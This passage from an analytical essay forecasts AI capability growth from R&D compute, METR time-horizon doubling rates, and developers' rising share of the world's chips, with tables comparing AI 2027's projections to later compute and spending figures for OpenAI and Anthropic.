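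Suppose OpenAI's R&D compute starts growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, while a rival with 80% as much keeps tripling its own every year. The rival overtakes OpenAI in about four months and has 13 times as much R&D compute after four years. If both companies use compute equally well, the rival's time horizon is then more than nine times as long as OpenAI's, and a forecast based on OpenAI would understate the field's time horizon by the same factor. Such a rival is plausible, since Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

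How much forecasters can learn about the sector from OpenAI's plan depends on why the company slows down. If chips, power or money become scarce for everyone, its rivals will slow down too, and its plan will be a useful indicator even though OpenAI isn't causing the slowdown. If OpenAI slows down because it has lost customers to Anthropic, its plan will be a poor indicator for the rest of the sector.

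Developers also learn from one another, which the model leaves out. In the second equation, OpenAI's algorithms improve only through OpenAI's own experiments. Suppose instead that OpenAI runs a quarter of the field's experiments and that every developer benefits equally from all of them. If OpenAI's compute growth then falls from four times a year to two while the others keep quadrupling theirs, its horizon growth falls by about 32% at first, instead of 50%. It falls by the full 50% only if every developer slows down as much. The long delays in the paper are therefore more plausible if the whole sector slows down than if only OpenAI does.

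### If AI speeds up its own development

By design, the model excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI so quickly that progress accelerates without faster growth in compute. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. OpenAI's staff has been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and if that continues while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems that do research could grow in number much faster than staff.

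METR examined this possibility at Anthropic, where it reviewed internal data from August to October 2026. It found that Anthropic's scores on a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

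This is hard to reconcile with a fixed link between compute and progress. If a constant multiplier links progress to R&D compute, a 1.9-fold acceleration requires compute growth to rise from, say, 4 times a year to 14. METR's finding covers only training compute, so growth in experimental compute may have sped up. But R&D's share of Anthropic's compute spending rose only from about half to two-thirds in a year, which would turn fourfold growth into roughly fivefold.

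The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

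OpenAI's data suggest that AI has become valuable in research but is far from replacing researchers. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents' success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. In a survey, its researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months, so they probably don't think compute is the only limit on their work.

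A 46% success rate on tasks of that length also implies a 50% horizon of about three hours at most on OpenAI's own work. METR estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for a model released eight months earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data like this that real research is much messier than benchmark tasks, and that AI's ability to do it has grown far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. If he is right, some of the apparent acceleration will not lead to faster research.

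### METR's faster doubling times

METR's later estimates of the doubling time are well below seven months. For models released since 2023, METR (2026) estimated 131 days using an enlarged set of tasks and 165 days using the old set. The blog post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a doubling time of four months since 2024. The table extends each rate from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts that model's time horizon at about 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%.

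| Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month tasks at 50% reliability | One-month tasks at 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (since 2019) | 3.3 times | Second quarter of 2028 | Second quarter of 2030 |
| 165 days (since 2023, old tasks) | 4.6 times | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Second quarter of 2029 |
| 131 days (since 2023, new tasks) | 6.9 times | Second quarter of 2027 | Third quarter of 2028 |
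| 4 months (since 2024) | 8 times | Second quarter of 2027 | Second quarter of 2028 |

At the faster rates, OpenAI's projected slowdown matters much less for these milestones. If AI systems can first complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2027, a slowdown starting in about 2028 would come too late to delay that milestone, and even the 80% milestone would be delayed only a little. The slowdown could still delay milestones for longer tasks by years.

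A shorter doubling time may also mean the multiplier in the model is too low. If R&D compute quadruples every year while the horizon doubles every 131 days, the multiplier is about 1.4 instead of 0.89. Extending the horizon from 12 hours to a month would then take about 7 times as much R&D compute, rather than 20 times.

The recent growth rate may not last, though. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimates current growth at about tenfold a year but forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) uses a sizeable share of developers' compute.

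The measurements are also very noisy. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At the 131-day rate, that range means models would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks sometime between August 2026 and November 2027. Lee notes that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of its upper limit, and that the recent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

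Extending any constant doubling time raises a further problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a time horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024, so some of the rapid growth after 2023 came from crossing this easier range.

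Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's November 2026 update, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on work that needs judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Research also involves choosing what to study, so a forecast for one-month software tasks doesn't apply to one-month research projects.

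### How long two developers can outgrow the sector

OpenAI's plan may become a better guide to the sector as the company's share of chips grows. In May 2026, Epoch AI pointed out that a developer with a small share can expand quickly by taking a larger part of each year's chips, even if suppliers don't speed up production. A developer can't increase its share indefinitely, so its growth eventually depends on how fast chip production grows.

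In Epoch AI's illustration, the top two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their share therefore grows by a third every year and doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years. The table sets the world stock at the end of 2025 to 100.

| End of year | World stock | Top two developers | Their share | Everyone else | Everyone else's growth that year |
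|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80 | – |
| 2026 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 220 | 2.8 times |
| 2027 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 580 | 2.6 times |
| 2028 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 1,420 | 2.4 times |
| 2029 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 2,980 | 2.1 times |
| 2030 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 3,820 | 1.3 times |

The top two would reach 100% of the world total in the middle of 2031. By the end of that year, they would need 81,920 units out of a world total of 72,900, which is impossible.

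The real limit would probably come much earlier, because "everyone else" includes Google and Meta, which need many chips for their own products. If other users kept half of the world's compute, the top two would reach their limit in early 2029. Much of the existing capacity is also committed under long contracts, though developers can sometimes buy access, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1.

More recent figures bring the limit closer. Epoch AI's September estimates give the two companies 18% of the working stock of compute at the end of 2025, and the world total grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If the two companies keep quadrupling their compute each year and the world total keeps growing at that rate, they would have half of the world's compute in the spring of 2028 and all of it by the end of 2029. These dates depend heavily on the growth rates. If the companies' compute instead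 grows 3.5-fold a year and the world's grows threefold, their share would take four and a half years to double.

As the share held by the top two in the table rises, their growth matters more to the total. If they only doubled their capacity in 2026 and everyone else kept to the same path, the world stock would grow by a factor of 2.6 instead of 3. The same change in 2030 would cut world growth to a factor of 1.7. Like the earlier calculation for OpenAI, this assumes that nobody else takes the chips they give up.

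#### What faster growth would cost

Once the top two developers use nearly all the sector's compute, they can't grow faster than the sector, so either their growth must slow or suppliers must expand faster. Faster expansion would be very expensive. Epoch AI expects total AI capex to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. It estimates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require capex to more than double every year, even with better chips.

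The 2025 figures show roughly why. The industry added 2.7 times as much compute as in 2024 while the hyperscalers' capex rose about 70%, so each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much compute. If that improvement continues, fourfold annual growth would require 2.5 times as much capex each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would reach $2.5 trillion in 2028, $6.3 trillion in 2029 and almost $16 trillion in 2030, or around 15% of today's world output. Chips have historically become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, and at that rate capex would have to triple annually. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

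If developers don't get the funding, their compute will grow more slowly. Capex growth of 70% and a 30% yearly improvement in chips would together multiply new capacity by about 2.2 each year. If OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at that rate, the time horizon in Whitfill and colleagues' model would double about once a year instead of every seven months. Compute would still grow, and Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly. Developers could also postpone the effect on training by giving it a larger share of their chips. Epoch AI estimated in an earlier article that this could let them keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for one or two more years.

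When a developer holds a large share of compute, it is also harder to treat its plan as an independent cause. In 2025 OpenAI could triple its power capacity whether or not global chip production sped up. A company with 40% of all compute could do the same only if chip factories and power suppliers expanded too, so its published projection is partly a forecast of what suppliers will deliver.

### The AI 2027 forecast so far

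In April 2025, AI 2027 instead forecast the world's supply of chips and then divided them among developers, so no company's plan could exceed what factories would make. It expected world compute to grow 2.25 times a year, reaching 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. It also expected the leading developer's share to grow 1.5 times a year, so that developer's compute would grow 3.4 times a year. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* who used a similar breakdown noted that the growth from a rising share has to end by definition.

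The forecast's summary puts the largest two or three developers at 15 to 20% each by the end of 2027. Its detailed breakdown has only two in that range, OpenAI at 20% and Google's frontier AI work at 16%. xAI follows at 12% and Anthropic at 11%. The forecast assumes for illustration that OpenAI leads.

| Quantity | AI 2027's forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, about 16 million running |
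| Leading developer's share, around the end of 2025 | 9% | 11% (OpenAI) |
| Leading developer's compute cost, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading developer's compute cost, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
| Leading developer's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | About $35 billion expected (OpenAI); $33.2 billion in nine months (Anthropic) |
| Leading developer's power, end of 2027 | 10 gigawatts | "Low double-digit" gigawatts forecast for 2027 (OpenAI) |

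AI 2027's forecast has done well on the leading developer's compute, but it probably underestimated the world total, and the gap is likely to grow. Total sales reached 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If that total multiplies by 2.6 each year, it will reach 52 million by the end of 2026, compared with the 40 million AI 2027 forecast. It will then reach 135 million by the end of 2027, of which about 106 million would be running if installation takes three months.

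OpenAI's share at the end of 2027 depends on how much power it has and which chips it installs. Epoch AI interprets "low double-digit" as perhaps 12 gigawatts. If OpenAI keeps its 2025 fleet and fills the other 10 gigawatts with chips between the GB200 and the Rubin systems planned for Abilene, it would have 14 to 24 million H100e. That is 13 to 23% of the running total, so the forecast of 15 to 20% is plausible.

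Anthropic would have 19 million H100e, or 18% of the total, if it quadrupled its capacity in both 2026 and 2027, well above the 11% in AI 2027's breakdown. SpaceXAI looks likely to fall short of the 12% it has in that breakdown, which would be nearly 13 million H100e, about nine times the planned size of Colossus 2.
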